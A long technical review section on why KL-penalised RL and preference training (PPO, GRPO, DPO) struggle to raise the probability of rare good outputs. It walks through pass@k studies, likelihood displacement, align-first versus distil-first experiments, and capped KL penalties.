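If an outcome has a probability of one in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 draws is about 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million draws.

N is the number of draws for one prompt, which is far smaller than the number in a whole training run. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) go through their training problems 20 times and sample eight responses to each problem every time, for a total of 160 draws per problem. If the outcome's probability stayed constant during training, the chances of seeing it would be as follows.

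| Probability of the outcome | Seen in one group of 8 | Seen in 160 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 15% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.016% |

An answer that appears for one prompt can become more likely for similar prompts, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. For example, a vinegar answer for one stained jumper can make vinegar more likely for the next one.

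### Why the gradient is small

On-policy methods average their updates over the policy's draws, so they weight each outcome by its current probability. In the simplest model, where every outcome has its own parameter, the expected update to that parameter is p·a, where p is the outcome's probability and a is its advantage. The same product drives the collapse Sinha and colleagues describe. For a one-in-a-million outcome with an advantage of 1, the average update is one millionth. In an actual run, about one draw in a million produces an update of ordinary size, and almost every batch contains no update for the outcome.

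With two outcomes and a reward gap of 1, the gradient on the log-odds of the better outcome is p(1 − p), where p is its probability. Following the exact gradient, raising p from one in a million to one half takes about 75,000 times as long as raising it from 10% to one half.

The KL penalty hardly changes this. The shaped reward includes a bonus for an outcome that has fallen below its reference probability, but the policy receives the bonus only when it draws that outcome. The penalty can still help indirectly by limiting how far the probabilities of common outcomes rise. Setting β to zero removes the learning trap but does not change the chance of drawing the outcome.

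GRPO has a further difficulty when a program marks answers 1 or 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every answer in a group is wrong, the mean reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The policy still changes as it trains on other prompts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that updates on easier prompts move the shared parameters, so a correct answer that the policy could once have found may become rarer before it is ever rewarded.

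### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

If only the KL penalty kept rare answers rare, removing it should make them more common again. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, without a KL term. They trained a Qwen model on 2,000 difficult maths problems, with eight responses per prompt, and used a program to check the final answers.

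They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Over training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The policy became more reliable on many problems but lost its occasional successes on others. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in existing models trained for maths and programming, and in a model they trained themselves for visual reasoning. On Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

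Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, as expected if missed draws were part of the problem, but the base model still overtook the trained one at large k. Yue and colleagues also added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. With it, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. A learning trap is an unlikely explanation, because a penalty this weak barely holds back a correct answer with a reward of 1. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the drop.

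*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions models solved before and after training. A question counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct, with up to 8,192 attempts per question on the maths benchmarks. ProRL-1.5B-v2, whose long training included a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed, and missed 175 that its starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance. If two identical models each had a one in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt, then after 8,192 attempts each, there would be a 47% chance that one had solved it and the other hadn't. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the imbalance.

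Wu and colleagues saw losses without a KL penalty too. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves the penalty out. On Minerva's 272 questions, with 256 attempts at each, the trained model gained 12 and lost 34, but it gained more questions than it lost on two small sets of competition problems.

### Losses that the learning trap can't explain

A learning trap limits how far a rare answer can rise. It can't explain why a correct answer becomes rarer than it was in the reference model, at least when every correct answer has a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. Wu and colleagues prove this for the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If correct answers to a question have a total probability of c under the reference, their total under the optimal policy is

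c·exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c·exp(1/β)).

This is never less than c, so expected pass@k can't fall at any k. At β = 0.1, the total probability of correct answers would rise from 0.01% to 69%. Every correct answer's probability grows by the same factor, so even correct answers that use an unusual method don't become rarer.

The observed losses must therefore come from how training approaches the optimum. Possible causes include finite sampling and the interference between prompts that Zhou describes. To test the interference explanation, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, but for prompts on which the base model got no correct answer in eight attempts, the method dropped the reward and applied only a KL penalty toward the base model. Across three random seeds, both pass@1 and pass@256 were higher than with ordinary GRPO. A penalty that would deepen a learning trap can thus protect rare answers that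 the policy hasn't yet drawn, but it doesn't help them rise above their original probability.

### The dispute over pass@k

A high pass@k doesn't always mean that a model can solve a problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task whose test set has only 30 possible answers. The base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. But guessing uniformly among 30 answers would be right at least once in 128 attempts 98.7% of the time, so a base model with varied wrong answers can match a trained model's pass@k by luck if it gets enough attempts.

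*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises the related objection that base models often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires a correct chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer). Another language model judges the reasoning, so errors in its judgments affect the measure.

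Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem and read the reasoning on the hardest questions that each model had solved. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The two findings are compatible, because a model can reach most of its correct answers to a question by luck and still have one sound solution. The samples are small, but they also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a set of tests. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the base model's advantage on questions with short numerical answers.

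The sampling settings can also hide rare answers. Yue, Wu and Zhou all evaluate at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95% of the probability. At that temperature, odds of 1,000 to 1 against a token become 100,000 to 1, and top-p may then exclude the token. An answer that depends on such a token could be missing from every sample even though the model gives it some probability. Pass@k at these settings therefore measures moderately rare answers better than extremely rare ones.

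Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@k falls but dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. In their runs, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others became unsolvable. They blame the losses on overtraining. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

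They argue that once a problem has one correct answer among eight, further updates can't improve its pass@256. If the true success rate were 1/8, pass@256 would already be almost exactly 1. But a problem with a success rate of 0.002 also occasionally gets one correct answer among eight, and its pass@256 is only 40%. Updating on that rare answer can make it more likely and so raise pass@256.

Updating the policy only on problems with no success in the current group raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The method scores a wrong answer −1, so it can lower the probability of the answers in a group of failures, where GRPO would do nothing. This leaves more probability for all other answers, including ones the policy has never sampled. The result doesn't show that the gain came from those answers, because the policy can sometimes solve many of the problems in this category.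 At a 10% success rate, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

### Adding answers from another source

A person or a stronger model can supply an answer that the policy would rarely draw. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they plotted. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison, in which supervised fine-tuning and DAPO started from the same model and used the same problem set. The Minerva scores were:

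| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% | 66.9% |

The base model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts. Fine-tuning on written solutions therefore made more questions solvable, while DAPO did better with only one attempt.

Cai and colleagues combined the two approaches. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model solved only after many attempts or not at all, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, their method raised average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method also changed which problems GRPO trained on, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain.

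In DPO, preference pairs can also remove the sampling trap, for example if an expert writes the vinegar answer and someone prefers it to the hot wash. But the learning trap can remain. If annotators disagree and β is too large, vinegar is still less likely than the hot wash at the optimum, even if the dataset contains a thousand copies of the pair.

### Responses in no pair

DPO's loss contains no term for a response outside the dataset, but training can still change that response's probability. The original stain-removal reference gives the hot wash a probability of 70%, cold water 29% and vinegar 1%. Suppose the dataset has only one pair, in which the annotator preferred vinegar to the hot wash. In a model with one adjustable score per response, DPO raises the score for vinegar and lowers the score for the hot wash by the same amount. After each score has moved by 2, the hot wash has a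 probability of 21% and vinegar 16%, while cold water has risen from 29% to 63% even though the annotator never saw it.

These are also the optimal probabilities for the original rewards at β = 0.5, but only because cold water's reward happens to lie halfway between the other two. If people hated the cold water answer, DPO would still give it 63%.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that any policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so if we multiply the probabilities of all responses in the data by the same factor and distribute the remaining probability over unseen responses in any way. This is because the ratios within each pair don't change. In the example, vinegar could fall to 0.16% and the hot wash to 0.21%, with the other 99.6% on a string of nonsense. The result holds with graded preferences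 as well as with one label per pair.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a policy with a separate parameter for every response, trained on a dataset in which each pair has one label and no response appears in more than one pair. They show that the loss approaches its lowest possible value as the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero, provided each preferred response keeps some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on responses that appear in no pair. For example, giving vinegar a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the hot wash 10⁻³⁰ brings the loss at β = 0.5 down to about 4 × 10⁻¹². Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't rule it out.

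Their result shows that these policies minimise the loss, but not that training finds them. In the three-response model above, more training raises vinegar's score without limit, so vinegar ends up with nearly all the probability. The bad optima become a practical danger when responses share parameters, so that changing one response's score also changes the scores of others.

Fisch and colleagues propose training the policy so that the difference between its log-ratios for two answers matches the difference between the scores an explicit reward model gives them, which sets a finite target for each pair. The method can also use pairs that no one has labelled, so a developer could add rare answers without collecting new preferences, as long as the reward model scores them correctly.

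### Likelihood displacement and squeezing

When DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones, researchers call it likelihood displacement.

Kim and colleagues traced part of the effect to similarities between responses. When they took one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely. Each pair's effect on its own responses was in the right direction, but the effects of other pairs could outweigh it.

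Whether a rare answer that appears in no pair becomes more or less likely then depends on the similar answers that do appear. For example, pairs that favour lemon juice over hot water might make vinegar more likely, while pairs whose rejected answer mentions vinegar for another reason, such as a bad suggestion to mix it with bleach, might make it less likely.

Another mechanism, squeezing, comes from the way a language model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a response the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and a fourth word, which appears in the rejected response, only 0.0001. Lowering the log-probability of the fourth word by gradient descent reduces its score, but also raises every other word's score in proportion to that word's current probability. With a step size of 1, the results are:

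| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 78% |
| Second | 29% | 21% |
| Third | 1% | 0.6% |
| Rejected | 0.01% | 0.002% |

The rejected word had almost no probability to lose, so the step raised the most likely word's probability by lowering that of the other two. A rare but good word can lose nearly half its probability in this way without appearing in the preference data.

DPO's push on the preferred response cancels this side effect at the first word where the two responses differ, because both words follow the same text. The texts then diverge, so nothing cancels the push against the rejected response's later words. Squeezing should therefore be worst when the rejected responses come from another model and contain words the policy would rarely use.

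In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) report a steep fall in the probability of rejected responses, suppression of responses more generally, and a dispersion effect on unseen responses. They found these effects in a small artificial model and in language models trained on maths and instruction following. They trace the instability in training to the interaction between the gradients on preferred and rejected responses, and find that simple regularisation reduces it.

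### How much the data must cover

Offline DPO trains on a fixed dataset, which must cover a wider range of responses than online methods with a KL penalty require. This is because a reward estimate can be accurate on the responses in the data but wrong about those a trained policy produces.

Let μ be the distribution of responses in the data, and suppose the estimate's average error on them is ε. Under a policy π, the average error is at most C·ε, where C is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses. If the policy can produce a response that the data never contain, C is infinite and the bound is useless. DPO's loss does not limit the probability of such responses, so a guarantee for every policy that fits the data requires the data to cover every response those policies might produce.

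An online method measures its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty also applies to responses outside the data. If the reward model's scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't make any response more than exp(1/β) times as probable as the reference does. At β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, even for a nonsensical string that gets the highest score. When the preference data come from the reference model, C can't exceed this limit either. The guarantee is weak but finite, and it requires good data only for responses that a policy close to the reference is likely to produce.

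Lowering β lets a rare good answer recover further, but it also lets the policy produce responses that the reward model has had less training on. Online methods need less coverage partly because they leave out outcomes far from the reference model.

Kim and colleagues add that how often a response appears in the data also matters. In their analysis, one DPO step changes a response's log-probability relative to the reference roughly in proportion to the response's frequency in the data, multiplied by the gap between its true win rate and the win rate the policy implies. Frequency therefore has the same role in DPO as the policy's own probability has in PPO. If vinegar appears in one pair in ten instead of one in a thousand, its expected update is a hundred times as large, other things being equal.

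They recommend including more high-quality responses and running DPO in rounds, each using the latest policy as the reference and a fresh set of pairs. They prove that this online version converges in a simplified model. But if the current policy writes all the new pairs, the sampling trap returns. With two responses per prompt, a one-in-a-million answer would appear in about two of every million pairs, so later rounds would still need some answers from people or a stronger model.

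## The distillation experiments

Developers who want a small model with good behaviour can distil a large model and then run preference training on the small one, or they can run preference training on the large model first and then distil it. The first order is cheaper and more common. Cha and Cho compared the two orders, and their results are the main experimental evidence for the low-recall trap.

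In the distil-first order, the reference is the small distilled model, which may have lost the desirable outcome. In the align-first order, the reference is the larger model, and the final distillation imitates the trained model's outputs with no reference in the objective. If a narrow reference blocks recovery of the desirable outcome, the align-first order should do better.

### The Gaussian set-up

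The first experiment again used points on a plane. The true distribution had eight equally likely Gaussian clusters on a 3 × 3 grid with the centre left empty. Each cluster had a variance of 0.05 in every direction, which is a standard deviation of about 0.22. The target was the corner cluster at (1.5, −1.5). A point's reward depended only on its distance d from the target's centre:

R = 10·exp(−2d²).

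A point at the centre earns 10, a point half a unit away earns 6.1, and a point in the middle of the next cluster earns 0.11.

Cha and Cho fitted a model with six Gaussian components to samples from all eight clusters. They then distilled this broad model into a narrow one with four components, or three in a stricter version. Before sampling from the broad model, they raised its component weights to the power of 1.25 and rescaled them. Cha and Cho had used the same device in their earlier distillation paper with a power of 100. A power of 1.25 is mild, since a component five times as heavy as another becomes only 7.5 times as heavy. Most of the lost recall therefore probably comes from having fewer components. (The value of 1.25 is from the appendix. A figure caption gives a different setting, so the strength of the distillation behind some of the results is uncertain.)

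In the distil-first order, the narrow model went through preference training. In the align-first order, the broad model was trained on preferences and then distilled in the same way, so both orders ended with a model of the same size. Cha and Cho used PPO, GRPO and two forms of DPO, with 20 random seeds for each setting. On-policy DPO drew new pairs from the current policy at every step, while off-policy DPO used one fixed set of pairs drawn from the initial reference model. The point with the higher reward was always labelled as preferred, so the labels had no noise.

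They compared the final models on four measures:

- Average reward.
- Target precision, which is higher when the model's samples fit the target more closely.
- Overall recall, measured on samples from all eight clusters.
- Overall precision, measured against the same eight clusters.

### The gap before preference training

Before any preference training, the broad model already had better recall and a slightly higher average reward than the narrow one. It also produced more than twice as many samples with near-maximum reward as the three-component model did. Cha and Cho call these differences modest and argue that preference training amplifies them.

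A twofold difference in the target's probability is far too small to cause a learning trap if it is the same in every run. Suppose the broad model gives the target a probability of 12% and the narrow model gives it 6%. With a reward gap of 8 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy would put more than 99.99% of its probability on the target with either model as the reference.

The same twofold gap could arise if about half of the narrow models kept the target and the rest lost it almost completely. The models that lost it could then be in a trap while the others were not. This explanation fits the later results better, because the distil-first models varied a lot from seed to seed and often lost the target in the three-component version. Anyone with the fitted models could settle the question by calculating the probability that each narrow model gave the target before training, which can be done exactly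 for a mixture of Gaussians.

### Results for the four algorithms

The align-first order did better with every algorithm.

| Algorithm | Reward and target precision | Variation between seeds | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Align-first higher in nearly all settings | Much smaller for align-first | Distil-first sometimes higher when β is 1 or more |
| GRPO | Align-first higher | Much smaller for align-first | Distil-first sometimes high, but unstable |
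| On-policy DPO | Align-first higher | Smaller for align-first | Broadly as with PPO |
| Off-policy DPO | Align-first higher in nearly all settings | Similar for both | Align-first higher throughout |

Overall precision was also higher for the align-first models, again with less variation between seeds.

With PPO at β of 0.5 or less, the align-first models learned the target, kept a high average recall and reached high rewards after few iterations. The distil-first models often stopped improving early, with few of their samples near the target. Their rewards levelled off quickly, so more training didn't help.

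When β was 1 or more, the distil-first models sometimes had better recall than the align-first ones, but their target precision collapsed. Cha and Cho call this "misleading recall" and attribute it to the models spreading probability indiscriminately over the plane. A simpler account is that a large β keeps the policy close to its reference, so the policy keeps whatever recall it began with.

Overall recall is a poor measure of recovery. A policy that put all its probability on the target cluster would have very low recall, because it would miss the other seven clusters, yet it would earn close to the highest possible average reward. The average log-probability of samples from the target cluster alone would directly measure whether the policy had recovered the target.

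Off-policy DPO may not remove the sampling trap in the distil-first runs. The pairs don't depend on what the policy draws during training, but the narrow reference generated them. If that model rarely produced the target, the dataset rarely contained it. Cha and Cho remark that a model with few modes can't easily produce new ones from a static dataset. Their explanation relies on missing data, so it would apply even if the reference had no part in the loss.

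Cha and Cho's version of GRPO subtracts the average reward of the batch and adds a KL penalty. Their result also may not apply to the version in *DeepSeekMath*, whose estimator limits how strongly the penalty can push against a rare outcome.

### How large β must be to block the target

The threshold formula for β gives a rough idea of which PPO failures the penalty could have caused. The calculation below, which Cha and Cho do not report, uses the paper's constants. It assumes that neighbouring clusters are 1.5 apart, as the target's coordinates suggest, and that the fitted components are as wide as the true clusters.

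Suppose the narrow model has lost the target but kept a cluster next to it. The density of a Gaussian with variance 0.05 falls by a factor of exp(d²/0.1) at distance d from its centre. At a distance of 1.5 the exponent is 22.5, so the reference makes the target's centre about six billion times less likely than the neighbour's centre. The reward gap between the two centres is 10 − 0.11, or 9.89. The target's centre should therefore become the more likely of the two once

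β < 9.89/22.5 = 0.44.

If the narrow model has also lost both of the target's neighbours, the nearest surviving cluster is 3 units away. The exponent rises to 90 and the threshold drops to 0.11.

| β | Odds of the target if a neighbour survives | Odds of the target if both neighbours are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 300,000 | 1 to 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 0.5 | 1 to 15 | 1 to 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.3 | 35,000 to 1 | 1 to 4 × 10²⁴ |
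| 0.1 | 10³³ to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

If the surviving clusters were selected at random, at least one neighbour would survive in 86% of the four-component models that had lost the target, and in 71% of the three-component ones. So 0.44 is the more relevant figure for most runs, though clusters don't survive at random in fitted models.

The threshold is more sensitive to the width of the components. A model with four components may have to widen some of them to cover eight clusters. If the component next to the target had a variance of 0.1, the exponent would halve and the threshold would double from 0.44 to 0.88. Other surviving clusters also take up probability, but they matter much less. Three more of them would lower the threshold only from 0.44 to about 0.42.

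The failures at β of 1 or more are therefore what we would expect from a learning trap, at least in runs where the narrow model had lost the target. If the broad model had kept a component at the target, it would not be in the same position, because a reward advantage of 8 or more would easily outweigh an ordinary difference in weights. This is the best evidence for the learning trap in the Gaussian experiment.

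The penalty is a less likely explanation for failures at β well below 0.44. The optimal policy should favour the target in most of those runs, so something probably kept the trained policy from reaching that optimum. Sampling is an obvious candidate. A policy centred on the neighbouring cluster gets a reward of about 0.11 at the centre and 0.39 one standard deviation closer to the target, so PPO has a weak signal about which way to move. If the nearest cluster is 3 units away, the reward there is about 0.0000002, and PPO gets practically no signal. The optimiser may also have settled on a poor arrangement of components, which happens more easily with four components than with six.

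Cha and Cho infer from the iteration sweep that the bottleneck is the initial model's coverage, not the training budget. That seems right, but the initial model is both the policy's starting point and its reference, and poor coverage could do harm in either role.

### The SmolLM2 set-up

For the language-model test, Cha and Cho used three sizes from the SmolLM2 family of open models. As in their earlier work on distillation, the 1.7-billion-parameter model stood in for the true distribution. They built three other models:

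1. A broad model with 360 million parameters, trained on text sampled from the 1.7-billion-parameter model at temperature 1.0.
2. A narrow model with 135 million parameters, distilled from the broad model at temperature 0.95.
3. An oracle with 135 million parameters, distilled from the broad model at temperature 0.8.

The oracle defined the target. Each text received a reward of 10·exp(−0.5·NLL), where NLL is its negative log-likelihood under the oracle, so more likely text received a higher reward. For DPO, the preferred text in each pair was the one more likely under the oracle.

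A policy can exploit a reward like this by repeating a few very predictable phrases. To discourage that, Cha and Cho reflected any reward above 8.46 back below that level, so that a score of 9 became 7.93. They chose 8.46 because 90% of the oracle's own texts scored below it. They also stopped training early. For PPO, they picked a checkpoint with a high average reward from before the variety of rewards fell sharply. For DPO, they picked the checkpoint with the largest reward gap between preferred and rejected texts.

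Every text began with the prompt "The" and ran to at most 128 tokens during preference training. PPO and on-policy DPO both used β = 0.7, and each result is an average over three seeds.

### What the language models did

With PPO, the final align-first model beat the distil-first model on reward, target precision and overall recall, and varied less between seeds. The 360-million-parameter model already beat the distil-first model on reward and target precision before it was distilled, so the advantage doesn't come only from that last step.

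With DPO, the align-first model again had higher reward and target precision, but the distil-first model had slightly higher overall recall. Cha and Cho attribute the difference in recall to the final distillation, which favours precision over recall, and they point out that a developer can adjust the balance through the sampling temperature. Their explanation is reasonable, but a developer who cares about variety as well as the target would still have to measure overall recall alongside the target results.

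It is less clear that the target was ever rare. The oracle comes from the broad model's text at a low temperature, so the texts it ranks highest are close to those the broad model already makes most likely. Distilling at temperature 0.95 pushes the narrow model in the same direction, as Cha and Cho's earlier precision scores suggest. Temperature alone should have made the target more common in the narrow model. The narrow model's smaller size may have had the opposite effect, but its lower average recall doesn't establish that the target was among the outputs it lost.

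The penalty was strong enough to make a learning trap possible in principle. No reward is above 8.46, so at β = 0.7 the optimal policy can improve the odds of the best text against the worst by a factor of at most about 180,000. Over 128 tokens, that is an average increase of only about 10% in each token's probability. This limit applies to both orders, and it would hurt the distil-first order more only if the narrow model gave the target texts a much lower probability than the broad model did.

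The early stopping is another difficulty, because the learning trap is a claim about where training settles, and these checkpoints come from before it has settled. Cha and Cho report that reward could keep rising after the selected PPO checkpoint, as the policy began to repeat a few high-reward sentences. This repetition is odd under a strong penalty. If the reference gives a sentence a log-probability of −50, a policy that always produced that sentence would incur a penalty of 35 for a reward of at most 8.46. Unless the repeated sentences were very short or already very likely, the policy had moved away from the penalised optimum, and the reference wasn't preventing this.

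Cha and Cho state several limits of their experiments. The models are small, and they say the findings need checking on models of around 70 billion parameters, where distillation and preference training may interact differently. The oracle's preferences are perfectly consistent, unlike people's. The experiments also use a single generic prompt, which can't represent the range of requests that users make, and that range might make the trap worse or milder.

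### Too many differences between the two orders

Changing the order of alignment and distillation changes at once the starting policy, the reference (or anchor) and the size of the model in preference training. The starting policy also affects the data, because the policy or the initial reference generates every sample and every pair. The align-first order did better in these settings, but the experiments therefore do not show how much of the difference came from the KL penalty. Rudner and colleagues' robot experiments isolated the anchor's effect better, because their references had the same mean and differed only in variance.

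The small models were large enough to represent the target, so a lack of capacity to represent it can be ruled out as a cause. A single Gaussian component can represent the target cluster, and the oracle in the language-model test has 135 million parameters, the same number as the narrow model. Size could still matter in other ways, for example if a smaller network is harder to improve by reinforcement learning.

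The distillation step at the end of the align-first order may also help by itself. Suppose an aligned Gaussian model gives the target component 60% and four others 10% each. Raising those weights to the power of 1.25 and rescaling them sharpens the distribution, which increases the target's weight to 70% without any preference training. The distil-first order applies the same sharpening before preference training, when the target is not yet the heaviest component, so it may reduce the target's weight. Sharpening doesn't fully explain the align-first order's advantage, because in the language-model PPO experiment the 360-million-parameter model was already ahead before it was distilled.

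A developer who can choose whether to align or distil first may not need to know what causes the difference. Aligning first gave higher reward and target precision across four algorithms, and extra training didn't close the gap in the Gaussian runs. It takes more compute, though, because preference training has to run on the larger model. The cause matters more to someone who has only the small model and must choose between lowering β and adding examples from another source.

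### An experiment that could separate the causes

A factorial experiment would vary the starting policy, the anchor and the size independently. In the Gaussian case, researchers would need a broad and a narrow model at each size (four and six components). They could make the large narrow model by training on data without the target cluster, and the small broad model by including extra samples from that cluster. They would also need to match the target's initial probability across the two sizes, so that the large and small models didn't also differ in recall.

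At each size, the two explanations make different predictions for two of the four combinations, as long as β is large enough for the narrow anchor to matter.

| Starting policy | Anchor | If only the learning trap matters | If only the sampling trap matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | Target becomes common | Target becomes common |
| Broad | Narrow | Target stays rare | Target becomes common |
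| Narrow | Broad | Target becomes common | Target stays rare |
| Narrow | Narrow | Target stays rare | Target stays rare |

Cha and Cho's PPO runs correspond to the first row with a large model and the last row with a small one. Both explanations predict the same result in those rows, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

The second row also fits Cha and Cho's limit argument, because the policy in that row doesn't start as a copy of its reference. If the policy gives the target's centre an ordinary density and the reference gives it the density of a neighbour's tail, the penalty is about 22.5·β from the first update. At β = 0.5 the penalty is about 11.25, which is more than the maximum reward of 10, but at β = 0.3 it is only about 6.75.

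For language models, the most informative single run would start from the narrow 135-million-parameter model and use the 360-million-parameter model as the anchor. If reward and target precision rose to the align-first level, the narrow anchor would be the likely cause of the lower scores. If they didn't, the likely cause would be the starting policy or the size of the network. The reverse run, with the broad model as the policy and the narrow one as the anchor, would show whether a narrow anchor can suppress a target that the policy can already produce. In both runs, the two models must share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because the penalty compares their probabilities token by token. Models from the same family usually share one.

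### The ICML version and related work

The abstract of the version listed by ICML 2026 describes the same two experiments and reaches the same conclusion as the 2025 abstract. Cha and Cho now refer to the reference's coverage of the distribution instead of its recall, and to specific target capabilities that distillation pruned instead of "rare yet desirable" behaviours. The new claim is narrower and easier to test, since it requires the capability to have been present before distillation and missing afterwards. The Gaussian experiment can meet that requirement in the runs where the narrow model lost the target cluster. The SmolLM2 experiment meets it less easily, because its target is text that the broad model already favours and that low-temperature distillation tends to promote.

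There seems to be no independent replication of these experiments yet. The nearest related work, *CTPD* (2026), distils from a teacher that has already had preference training, the order Cha and Cho recommend. It does so because small models have limited capacity and struggle to match the alignment of larger ones. The paper mainly addresses a practical problem: teacher and student often split text into different tokens, so the student can't copy the teacher's token probabilities directly. It also notes that researchers have studied distillation much more for pretraining and instruction tuning than for preferences. *CTPD* may make aligning before distilling easier across model families, but it doesn't test whether a distilled reference blocks recovery.

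## Weakening, moving or removing the KL penalty

Cha and Cho changed the reference, the starting policy and the size of the model at once. A cleaner test would change only the KL penalty. If the penalty keeps a good outcome rare, loosening it should make that outcome more common. Researchers have loosened it in several ways, but nearly all measured average scores and didn't count how often a particular rare outcome appeared.

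### Removing the penalty

The simplest change is to set β to zero, as in DAPO and Dr. GRPO, another GRPO variant from 2025. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) tested this in *SAGE*, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in maths. Removing the penalty raised the training reward, but pass@1 on the test problems fell from 26.6% to 25.8% and pass@256 from 71.4% to 70.1%, averaged over three sets of competition-style problems and five random seeds. Differences this small could be due to chance.

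*CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models trained on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives its GRPO results. The MATH score is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The capped penalty in the last row of each group is the paper's own method.

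| Model | Penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Before training | 41.0% | 48.9% |
| | None | 61.0% | 35.0% |
| | Ordinary KL, β = 0.04 | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| | Capped KL, β = 0.04 | 60.0% | 46.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | Before training | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| | None | 72.4% | 41.2% |
| | Ordinary KL, β = 0.04 | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| | Capped KL, β = 0.04 | 69.9% | 55.7% |

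The ordinary penalty clearly slowed these models' progress in maths, but it's less clear that it created a learning trap. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(25), or about 70 billion. The penalty therefore probably slowed training rather than setting a low limit on the accuracy the models could eventually reach.

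Without the penalty, both models also lost about 14 or 15 points on TruthfulQA. The reward checked only maths answers, so nothing in the objective discouraged this loss. To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained the smaller model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. TruthfulQA fell to 37.9% with correct answers alone and to 31.0% with wrong answers alone. Training on wrong answers alone also cut the MATH score from 41% to 29%. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer, including valid steps and ordinary grammar, and Li and colleagues think this makes the model forget things it could do before. With the KL penalty, the model trained on wrong answers alone scored 42% on TruthfulQA and 40% on MATH.

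### Capping the penalty

Li and colleagues wanted to keep this protection while letting rare tokens become common. They replaced the reference in the penalty with a mixture of the policy and the reference:

log[π_θ / (w·π_θ + (1 − w)·π_ref)].

Here w is the policy's share of the mixture, which they set to 0.8. The fraction can't exceed 1/w however small the reference probability is, so the penalty on a token can't exceed log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The ordinary log-ratio is 13.1 for a token with a probability of one in a million under the reference and one half under the policy.

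In principle, capping the penalty removes the learning trap for a single token. For the earlier one-in-a-million outcome, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy assigns a probability of 2.2% under the ordinary penalty and more than 99.99% under the capped one. The capped result is almost the same for a one-in-a-trillion outcome.

But the mixture also weakens the penalty on ordinary changes, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. When the policy is close to the reference, the new divergence is only about (1 − w)² times the old one, or one twenty-fifth at w = 0.8. Li and colleagues compared it with an ordinary penalty at the same β. Much of the gain in maths could therefore have come from a weaker penalty overall rather than from any special treatment of rare tokens. An ordinary penalty with β near 0.0016 would have been a fairer comparison.

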